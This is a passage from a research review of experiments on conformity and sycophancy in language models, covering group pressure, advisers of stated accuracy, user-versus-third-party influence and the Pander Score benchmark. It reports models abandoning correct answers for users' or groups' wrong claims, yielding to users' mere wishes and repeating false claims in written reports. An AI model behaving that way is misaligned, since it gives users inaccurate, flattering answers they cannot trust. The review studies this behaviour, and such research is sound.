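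Each model filled a blank in a sentence, such as one about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be "surprisingly" something. If a model usually wrote "delicious" and occasionally wrote "flavorful", Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked it to choose between those two words and two fillers, first alone and then after up to ten participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. They also tried words that the model had never written in 100 attempts, which gave the sentence a meaning close to the original, partly similar or largely different.

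With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group's rose by 49 percentage points when the group chose another of the model's own words. It rose by 30 points for a new word with a close meaning, by 24 for a partly similar word and by 0 for a distant one. All six models moved toward the group's answer in the first three cases, but by different amounts. When the group chose another of the model's own words, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

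The same influence from the group can produce a large shift or almost none, depending on how strongly the model already favours another word. Suppose the group's answer multiplies the odds of its word by ten. A word that starts at odds of 1 to 4 against the model's favourite rises from 20 to about 71 percent, a shift of 51 points. A word that starts at 1 to 10,000 rises only to about 0.1 percent. The zero shift for distant words therefore shows that a group's implausible suggestions don't change frontier models' answers on this task, but not that the models give those suggestions less weight.

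Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate shifts toward words a model had already written with informational influence, and shifts toward new words with something closer to normative influence. The second label is doubtful, because a model that never wrote "tasty" may still rate it as a good answer when someone offers it, and could treat the group's choice as evidence of which word fits best. More than one word often fits, so these shifts do not show that the models accepted answers they would otherwise have rated as wrong.

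The results resemble Asch's in one respect, as the effect levelled off when the group grew. A single participant shifted answers toward the model's own alternatives by 22 points, and the effect grew up to five participants but changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Asch's students sometimes accepted a line that was wrong by more than an inch, but no frontier model shifted by more than 2 points in any choice that included a distant word. The experiment used only ten sentences, none with a factual answer, so this resistance may not generalise to other questions.

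### Friends, experts and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied who the group was. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, with a statement that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group was right at random half the time, whatever its label, so its answers carried no information about which answer was correct, though the models had no way to detect this.

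The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answer matched that of nine sources who were wrong.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models, with a difference of no more than 2 percentage points on any set of questions. Bajaj and Tiganj call these rates harmful conformity, but they include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the models erred about 11 percent of the time with no group, and on a yes-or-no question any wrong answer matches a wrong group's answer. Nine other models therefore added only about 5 points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25. The high rates for moral judgment are even harder to interpret, because some models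 disagreed with the answer key on more than a third of those questions with no group present.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far a wrong group moved the model's log-odds toward its answer on the reading questions. Nine experts moved them by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. By Bayes' rule, these shifts would be right if the nine sources were independent and each was correct about 71 percent of the time for experts, 60 percent for models and 56 percent for friends. Those are modest accuracies to assume for people answering simple questions about a passage. But if the nine had copied one another, even the shift for friends could be too large. The ordering makes sense if experts know more, but the prompt offered no proof of their expertise.

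Bajaj and Tiganj then had one person and one language model give opposite answers. The models being tested seldom changed the answer they had given alone. When they did, they moved toward the person in 81 to 95 percent of cases if the person was an expert, but in only 28 to 40 percent if the person was a friend.

### Does yielding to a group predict yielding to a user?

In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether 15 models would yield to a wrong answer given either by an authoritative user or by three other agents who all agreed. Models that yielded more often to the user also tended to yield more often to the group. The correlation was about 0.56, so yielding to the user accounted for 31 percent of the variation in yielding to the group. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.83.

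Zhang and Chen attribute the correlation to a shared mechanism of social compliance. In three small models, they found that the user and the group shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions. But both prompts asserted a wrong answer, which alone could produce similar shifts. Showing that the similarity is social would require a version with no speaker, like Hu and Qu's. The correlation may also have a simpler cause, since models with small leads flip more often under any kind of pressure.

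How firm a model appears can also depend on the test. Zhang and Chen describe Qwen2.5-7B as relatively robust, yet in the study by Qu and colleagues it abandoned more correct answers than any other model when a group gave the wrong answer. A high conformity score is some reason to expect a model to yield to users, but it can't replace a test with users.

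## Language models given advice of stated reliability

Most of the group experiments give a model other people's answers without stating how often those people are right. A researcher judging whether the model moved too far toward those answers must then guess how reliable the model should have assumed the people were. Stating the adviser's accuracy in the prompt removes the need to guess. On a question with two possible answers, the researcher then needs only the model's initial confidence to calculate, using Bayes' rule, how confident it should be after the advice.

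In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, based an experiment on this principle. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong latitude was always 50 percent above or below the right one, and Gemma answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

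In the second turn, the researchers told Gemma that another language model had answered the same question and was known to get, for example, 70 percent of such questions right. They had invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. It agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no visible answer, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50 percent (chance level) to 100 percent. The conversation either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers ran 2,000 questions for each of the 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and first-answer visibility.

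Researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it because the model's only record of a conversation is the text it is given. They can save the answer, delete it from that text and ask again, which they can't do with a person. They can also measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to "a" and "b" as the next piece of text. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues rescaled them to match, as closely as possible, how often the model was right on 40,000 other questions.

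### One trial by hand

Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident in its first answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70 percent picks the other option. The odds should fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is 63 percent. Gemma should keep its answer, but its confidence should fall by 17 percentage points. If the adviser agrees, the odds should rise to 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, and Gemma's confidence should rise by 10 points to 90 percent.

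Kumaran and colleagues divided the change in confidence they observed by the change that Bayes' rule requires. This overweighting ratio is 1 for an ideal observer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. At those ratios, the opposing adviser in this trial would lower Gemma's confidence in its first answer by 43 points instead of 17, to 37 percent. Gemma would then switch to an answer that is probably wrong, given what it knew and what the prompt told it about the adviser. The supporting adviser would raise its confidence to 91 percent, almost exactly what Bayes' rule requires.

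The excess must come from advisers of middling or poor accuracy. When an adviser who is always right disagrees, an ideal observer's confidence drops to zero, and a model's can't drop further. The confidence levels below which Gemma usually switched answers also show that it gave too much weight to weak advisers. An ideal observer switches only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. For advisers who were right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, Gemma's switching points were 77, 92 and 96 percent. It therefore usually gave up an answer it held with 75 percent confidence when an adviser no better than chance disagreed.

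Part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice comes from measuring confidence in percentage points, because a model at 80 percent can lose 80 points but gain only 20. If Gemma had treated the 70 percent adviser as 87 percent accurate whether it agreed or disagreed, the ratios in this trial would have been about 2.6 for opposing advice and 1.6 for supporting advice. The measured ratio for supporting advice is lower than 1.6, but it also includes more accurate advisers, for whom the 100 percent limit restricts the ratio more, so it is unclear how much of the asymmetry is real.

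The calculation also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's. The prompt described the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same dataset, which is a reason to expect shared mistakes. If both are right on 60 of every 100 questions like this one, rather than the 56 expected under independence, Gemma should stay at 67 percent after a disagreement and rise only to 86 percent after an agreement. It would then have overweighted both kinds of advice by more than the ratios indicate.

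### Seeing its own answer

Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see its first answer. Across all kinds of advice, it switched 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. Some of the switches in the hidden condition are noise, because the model has to answer afresh. The averages imply that it switched about 12 percent of the time when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. It never switched when its answer was shown and it received no advice.

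Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer was a single letter with no reasoning attached, from which an ideal observer would learn nothing. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who come to think better of an option because they chose it. When the researchers planted wrong answers to very easy questions about which of two numbers was even, Gemma changed them 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answers to such questions, so it was not just copying the letter it saw.

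The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer about equally often whether or not it could see the first one. The evidence warrants the opposite pattern, because another model's answer can provide new information, unlike a repeat of Gemma's own. The result resembles that of the swap experiment by Trouche and colleagues, in which people favoured whichever number was labelled as their own estimate.

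The two errors have opposite effects, and both occur in an ordinary chat because the first answer stays in view. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost Gemma got from seeing its first answer, they found that it still gave opposing advice twice the influence it deserved. But the boost more than offset this. When Gemma could see its first answer, its final confidence after disagreement averaged 9 points above the Bayesian figure, compared with 30 points below it when the answer was hidden. Even with an average this close to the right figure, there can still be large errors on individual questions. A tester who looked only at final confidence when the first answer was visible would conclude that Gemma was slightly stubborn and would miss its strong reaction to disagreement.

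In the group experiments, models often switched more when their first answer stayed in the conversation. But when Kumaran and colleagues changed only whether the answer was visible, they found that visibility reduced switching. The high switching rates in Hu and Qu's study therefore probably have another cause, such as the repetition of the wrong claim or the wording of the second request.

### Other models

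The table compares Gemma 3 12B with three other models. The last column gives the average gap between each model's final confidence and the Bayesian figure when the model could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed with that answer.

| Model | Ratio for opposing advice | Ratio for supporting advice | Switched when opposed, answer hidden | Switched when opposed, answer visible | Confidence gap, answer visible |
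|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | 85.0% | 39.2% | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 73.8% | 39.2% | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 87.9% | 83.8% | −25 points |
| o1-preview | not available | not available | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

All four models switched answers less often when they could see their first answer. The three with available probabilities also overreacted to disagreement. OpenAI did not provide probabilities for o1-preview, so only its switches are known. In Gemma 3 27B the two errors cancelled almost exactly on average, while GPT-4o switched nearly as often with its first answer visible as with it hidden. For the visible condition, the experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o deferred too much, but not that the Gemma models did.

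A fifth model, an early DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters, could not use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2 percent) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7 percent).

The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude. A statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions also predicted Gemma's confidence on school mathematics problems. But all five language models were released by early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models can do well when they know how reliable a partner is. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) found that seven newer models made the best choice in 81 to 99 percent of decisions about whether to rely on, check or help such a partner.

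### The comparison with people

People also stick to a first answer they can see, but they usually give opposing advice too little weight. This bias, called egocentric discounting, leaves them too close to their first answer, whereas disagreement moved these models too far from theirs, at least when they couldn't see it. Only the directions of these effects can be compared directly, not their sizes, because the weight of advice is a share of the distance between two estimates and the overweighting ratio is a ratio of changes in confidence.

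The closest human equivalent of the hidden condition is the study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in which people who saw others' opinions before forming their own used them with little bias. Gemma moved more than two and a half times as far as it should have. So the models' overreaction to disagreement, unlike people's discounting of advice, doesn't depend on having their own answer in view.

The adviser in this experiment was another language model, not the user, so a tendency to please the user is not an obvious explanation. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that training on human approval might still have made the models deferential toward anyone who contradicts them. But they argue that simple sycophancy would make the models overreact to agreement as much as to disagreement, which the results do not show. A model that is already fairly confident has little room to overreact to agreement,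 which weakens this argument. Their stronger argument is that a model that only tended to agree would not become so much harder to sway after seeing its own answer.

### Private clues and other people's decisions

Researchers can also use stated accuracy by putting all the evidence in the prompt, so that the model's own knowledge of the subject doesn't matter. Economists do this with people in cascade tasks, where each participant receives a private clue, sees what earlier participants decided using their own clues, and then decides. Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave such tasks to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

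In the medical task, a patient had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, with equal probability. The model received one symptom and diagnoses from one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. The symptom and each diagnosis had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right disease. The clues and experts were right 55 percent of the time in a legal task and 70 percent of the time in an investment task.

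Zhong and colleagues estimated from the models' answers how much weight the models gave each source. This weight multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule requires it to be 1 for every source. The last column of the table shows how accurate the advisers would have had to be to justify the weights they received.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers | Accuracy implied by the weight on advisers |
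|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the high weights in the legal task as a shift toward something like normative influence when evidence is weak. But the weights imply that the models treated an expert with a stated accuracy of 55 percent as 58 percent accurate and underrated the better advisers, so they may simply have distinguished too little between the stated figures. That cannot fully explain the result, because in the legal task the models gave their own clue only about half as much weight as an equally reliable expert. However, the three tasks also differed in subject, and nothing in the set-up made the experts' approval matter to the model.

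The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight. In the study by Bajaj and Tiganj, human experts influenced models more than other models did, but the prompts did not say how accurate either group was, so a model could treat the word "expert" as evidence of accuracy. When the prompt states that both kinds of adviser are equally accurate, the label gives no further evidence of accuracy.

Overall, these models' answers were much closer to Bayes' rule than Gemma's were. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues gave them every number they needed in the prompt and told them to reason step by step, while Gemma had to reply immediately with a letter.

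*Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) provides a human baseline for almost the same medical case, with 40 students at the University of Basel playing an assistant physician. The students gave their own symptom a weight of 1.03, fellow assistants 0.85 and the medical director 1.12, although they had been told that all the doctors were equally accurate. The director's rank had a large effect when the evidence was evenly balanced. When a single fellow assistant contradicted the symptom, 70 percent of students still went with the symptom, compared with 37.5 percent when the director contradicted it.

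Schöbel and colleagues forced their weights to add up to three, so the two studies' weights are on different scales, and the ratios between weights are easier to compare. The students gave a colleague of equal rank 0.83 times as much weight as their own symptom, and the models gave a fellow clinician about 1.17 times as much. Their choices were closer than these ratios. When the symptom and the colleagues' diagnoses cancelled out, students followed the symptom 57 percent of the time and models 54 percent.

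The students relied on themselves more in an abstract version with coloured balls drawn from urns, where private information had a weight of 1.22 and other people's decisions 0.78. The review *Majority rules* describes this as the usual result in cascade experiments. It notes that relying on private information helps when earlier participants were wrong, but they were usually right.

### Advice that helps on hard questions and harms on easy ones

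Knowing an adviser's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will improve a model's answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how the benefit depends on the model's own ability. They gave arithmetic problems to nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each problem, they drew 48 answers from the model to measure how often it succeeded without help. They then added a suggestion, presented as either a calculator's output or a remark from the user. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, a wrong suggestion might be 137.

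A wrong suggestion close to the right answer raised the models' success rate from 0.4 to 15.6 percent on problems they almost never solved alone, perhaps because it showed them roughly where the answer lay. The same kind of suggestion cut their success rate from 76.3 to 22.4 percent on problems they usually solved alone, and from 100 to 40.8 percent even on problems they had always solved.

From such figures, Kawada and Kellis calculate how accurate a source must be before it does more good than harm. Let G be the model's success rate alone, P⁺ its rate after a correct suggestion and P⁻ its rate after a wrong one. The source helps if its accuracy is higher than

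(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

Suppose a model with a success rate of 76.3 percent alone and 22.4 percent after a wrong suggestion reaches 98 percent after a correct one. Suggestions would then raise its overall success rate only if the source were right more than 71 percent of the time. On the problems that models almost never solved, this threshold is below zero, so even a source that is always slightly wrong would help.

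In all nine models, the threshold ranged from below zero on some problems to at least 0.68 on others. A source that is right 60 percent of the time would therefore help each model on some problems and harm it on others, so no rule based on the source alone, such as "always consult this calculator", was optimal for any of them.

However, a simple rule can lose little accuracy. When a source was right 80 percent of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with the best possible rule, and by almost nothing in some models, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

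Advice would also influence an ideal observer less on questions it knew well, but it would never make the observer less accurate on average, since the observer could always keep its own answer. The models lost accuracy because they gave too little weight to what they already knew. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial lead, in log-probabilities, remained after it received a suggestion, excluding the direct effect of the suggestion itself. An ideal observer would keep the whole lead, but these models kept only 20 to 65 percent of it, and they kept less when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user.

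If advice removes a fixed share of an answer's lead over the alternatives, the answers a model was most confident in lose the most. This could help explain why most of the assistants Yao and colleagues tested changed high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones.

It could also explain why Gemma overreacted to disagreement but not to agreement. In the trial above, Gemma ended at 37 percent after opposing advice and 91 percent after supporting advice. A model would reach both figures if it kept 65 percent of its initial lead and treated an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70 percent as right 81 percent of the time. Losing the rest of the lead would add to the effect of opposing advice and offset part of the effect of supporting advice. This is only a possible mechanism, because Kawada and Kellis tested different models on different questions.

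Adoption depended on which wrong answer was suggested, as well as on its source. Gemma-4-31B adopted 65.4 percent of suggestions that matched its own most common mistake on a problem, but only 6.4 percent of comparable wrong answers. Some difference is reasonable, because a suggestion that already seemed plausible should end up more probable than one that did not. But an adviser that shares the model's typical mistakes, as another language model might, can mislead it much more often than the adviser's accuracy suggests.

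Models may adopt a mistake even when they can recognize it. Kawada and Kellis also gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. In separate trials, the models first judged whether a solution was valid and then solved the puzzle when given that solution. They adopted 93 to 100 percent of the solutions that they had correctly rejected.

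## Experiments that change who makes the claim

If a model switches to B after a user says "I think it's B", a tester can find out how much the user mattered by attributing the same claim to another source. If the model switches just as often when a friend or a textbook gives B, a tendency to please the user can't be the whole explanation. If it switches more often for the user than for a stranger who is equally likely to be right, that suggests sycophancy, because the two claims deserve the same weight. Some of the group experiments compared experts, friends and other models in this way, but most of them did not include the user as a speaker.

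### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues made the comparison with four models released in 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from the MMLU-Pro test and kept those that a model answered correctly by itself. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated highest.

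In one version the user said, "I believe the answer is B." In another, the user reported that a friend or someone else had chosen B. The remaining versions attributed B to a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook, several independent references or a lookup tool that the model called.

Every kind of speaker led the models to abandon some correct answers, and credible sources did so far more often than the user. The lookup tool was especially persuasive. When the user said the tool had returned B, most models answered B almost as often as when the tool itself returned it. The same patterns appeared when the claim came after the model's first answer.

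In another test, Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as a reasonable listener would. Following a 90 percent source can be good reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer. But the researchers did not compare how much the models changed their answers with how confident they had been at first, so the results show that the models ranked the sources sensibly, not that they deferred by the right amount.

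Apart from the tool's results, all these claims reached the model in the user's message. A model that tends to agree with users could therefore have treated a quoted professor's view as the user's own. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues had the user and the source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt, then repeated the prompt with the two answers swapped. When models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that put agreement with the user first would have sided with the user more often.

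### The user's extra influence

Models also followed the user more often than the friend or other person. Neither gave reasons or credentials, so if the models were responding only to evidence, they must have had some other reason to treat the user's word as stronger evidence. Perhaps a user who says "a friend thought it was B" is passing on an opinion without endorsing it, which is weaker evidence than the user's own belief. But the same gap would appear if training had taught the models to favour users.

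Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found a similar gap in seven small, older models, which adopted wrong answers more often after "I believe" than after "They believe". Whether users introduced themselves as beginners or professors hardly mattered, changing the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested, by contrast, responded strongly to experts. The models' size and age may explain the difference, but so may the wording, because Wang and colleagues had users vouch for their own expertise. A listener might reasonably discount such a claim, but not ignore it almost completely.

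An additional test by Shapira and colleagues provides some of the strongest evidence that models do more than weigh testimony. In this test, users expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." A wish is no evidence that B is correct, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave way on 57.7 percent of questions, almost exactly as often as when users stated a belief or a doubt (57.4 percent). Qwen2.5-7B gave way more often to wishes (73.6 percent) than to beliefs and doubts (51.3 percent).

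These are small models, and some of the switches may have had other causes. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option can move a model toward it, and "Please let it be B" is close to an instruction. Still, trust in the user's knowledge is a hard way to explain the results. An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut Llama's rate to 4.3 percent for wishes but only to 21.8 percent for beliefs and doubts. Qwen's rate fell to 41.8 percent for wishes and barely changed for beliefs and doubts. The models' response to wishes therefore seems at least partly separate from their response to claims.

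Information about the user can also increase agreement even when it gives no reason to believe the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed directly before the user's message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that needed correction, by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality and circumstances also raised this rate, even when that person was not the user. Long analytical text lowered it slightly.

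### Separating the user from the opinion

In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the same probability under three conditions. In one task, the model judges how likely a negotiation is to end in a deal, given the conversation so far and a further piece of evidence. In the "abstract" condition, nobody offers an opinion. In the "third-party" condition, the prompt adds that a person with a common first name believes there will be a deal. The "user" condition replaces the name with "I". The other tasks concern whether an action is moral and whether it is acceptable in a particular country.

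Atwell and colleagues measure each shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If *p* is the model's probability in the third-party condition and *q* its probability in the user condition, the extra shift due to the user is

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A rise from 60 to 70 percent is a shift of 0.44, and so is a rise from 90 to about 93 percent, because both multiply the odds by the same amount. The table gives the average shifts when each model answered once and when it answered five times with some randomness.

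| Model | Third party, one answer | Extra for user, one answer | Third party, five answers | Extra for user, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

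In GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion produces about four fifths of the shift that the user's does. A probability of 50 percent would rise to 58 percent after a third party's opinion and to 60 percent after the user's.

The two small Llama models behaved very differently. When they answered once, they ignored a third party's opinion or moved slightly away from it, so the whole shift was specific to the user. A user's opinion would raise Llama 3.2 1B's estimate from 50 to 76 percent, but being the user hardly makes someone that much better at predicting how strangers' negotiations will end. The size of the effect depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities, though. When Llama 3.2 1B answered five times, a third party's opinion also moved it, and the user-specific part fell to about two thirds of the total shift.

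The third-party condition is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some of the third-party shift could be an attempt to agree with the user. In other settings, giving the user's opinion more weight could be justified, for instance if the question were about the user's own job. But on the tasks in BASIL, the user had no obvious advantage over the named person, and every model in the table gave the user's opinion more weight.

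### When too much influence reduces error

The user's influence can make a model's probability more accurate if the model would otherwise have reacted too little to the evidence. Suppose the evidence about a negotiation should raise the probability of a deal to 80 percent, but the model stops at 65. The user then gives an opinion that doesn't explain why that figure is wrong, and the model moves to 72, which reduces its error from 15 points to 8. If the model had instead overreacted and reached 90 percent, the same push in log-odds would have moved it to about 93 and increased its error from 10 points to 13.

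Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in most of their models. In GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by about 10 percentage points where the model had already overreacted and lowered it by about 10 where the model had moved too little. These effects largely cancelled, so the change across all cases was only about 1 point, even though the influence on individual cases was large. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because any upward push usually reduces the error in a probability that is too low and always increases the error in one that is too high.

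BASIL's definition of error is also a problem, because it calculates the correct probability from the evidence about the negotiation alone and ignores the user's opinion. Suppose that evidence supports a 60 percent chance of a deal, and the user, who predicts such outcomes correctly 70 percent of the time, expects one. An ideal observer who knew the user's record would move to about 78 percent, but BASIL would count this as an error of 18 points. The measure is appropriate only if the user's opinion deserves no weight. The comparison between the user and the third party does not depend on this assumption, so it is the more useful part of the method.

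### When the user cannot see the answer

Psychologists hide people's answers from the group to reduce normative influence. Shapira and colleagues applied this idea to language models by telling the four models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

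The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both conditions. To check that the models had not overlooked the instructions, Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also had the models choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the reply, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way, so the best choice sometimes depended on the audience. These checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when choosing.

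The result is good evidence that the models were not calculating, case by case, that agreement would please the reader. But the score never depended on the user's approval, which removed much of the reason to please the reader, even when the user could see the answer. So the test can't show what models do when approval has consequences.

The fruit-voting experiment by Bito and colleagues, which had no correct answer, did attach consequences to approval. GPT-5.1 hardly responded when a single sentence changed the ballot from secret to named, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. An audience can therefore affect a model's answer when the prompt makes the audience's reaction matter. These experiments did not test whether the same is true for factual questions.

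### Why a trained habit could pass the same test

A model that agrees with users regardless of its audience may still have picked up the habit from training on approval. A shop assistant whose employer has rewarded politeness for years may thank a self-service machine without expecting any benefit. Similarly, a model may have learned to agree because agreement earned higher ratings, and then keep agreeing when nobody is watching. During training, the person whose approval mattered would normally have seen the answer, so the model would have had little chance to learn to stop agreeing when that person was absent.

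There is some evidence that people favor responses that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants preferred the sycophantic model and considered it more capable and more moral. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices between responses. The share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 points in public votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

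The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. When users made invalid moral claims, ratings favoured agreement by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but disagreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Human ratings therefore don't consistently reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even data full of correct claims could teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

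*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a simple experiment from Azarbal and colleagues to show how this could happen. The training examples ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the user supplies an answer that is always correct, so the model learns to confirm it. When users later supply wrong answers, the model confirms those too, even though nobody rewarded it for endorsing an error.

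Users were perfectly reliable in training, and such a model went on treating them that way. This behavior could equally be called a habit of agreement or excessive trust in users. Changing the audience would not show which description is right, since neither depends on who reads the answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with automated judges that scored its answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose values likely to make a judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than in models trained with judges that gave the same values less weight. This supports the idea that training can create the habit, but suggests the effect is modest, at least in one small model.

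Models seem to respond to signs of reliability, but they also give users' views more weight than other people's without good reason. A habit of agreeing with users could explain this extra weight, but not why models side with a professor against the user or follow a source more often when its stated accuracy is higher. Comparing a model before and after preference training is a more direct way to find out where the extra weight comes from.

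### Questions and instructions

The tests so far mostly score a choice or a probability, but users usually read prose, in which a model can move toward the user's view without reversing its answer. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this shift. It covers 349 claims, including the claim that daily social media use makes adolescents noticeably more anxious and depressed. Each claim has 32 prompts, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two other language models judged how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each reply expressed.

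The Pander Score is the slope of the reply's confidence on the user's confidence, with both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the reply's confidence moves a fifth as far as the user's. Prompts written to sound sceptical expressed an average confidence of 19 percent, and those written to sound convinced expressed 78 percent. If a model with a score of 28 expressed 40 percent confidence to the sceptical user, it would express about 59 percent to the convinced one.

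The score is meant to exclude changes that new evidence would justify. Botas and colleagues therefore chose claims about which a user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and had the prompts written without new evidence. Two judges checked every prompt, and either could have it removed. The remaining prompts offer the model only the user's opinion, which may still deserve a little weight. But on public questions like these, a reasonable listener would change their view very little after learning what one unidentified person thinks.

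Some prompts ask a question, while others give the model a task that takes the claim for granted. Accepting the premise of a task is often fine, as when someone preparing for a debate asks for arguments in favour of school uniforms. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only prompts for which two judges were at least 90 percent certain that the truth mattered. In their example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The table gives the scores of six leading models from August 2026.

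| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher on instructions than on questions. A model that disputes a claim in conversation may therefore repeat it without comment in a report. A model can avoid this without refusing the task. When asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 reproduced the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number.

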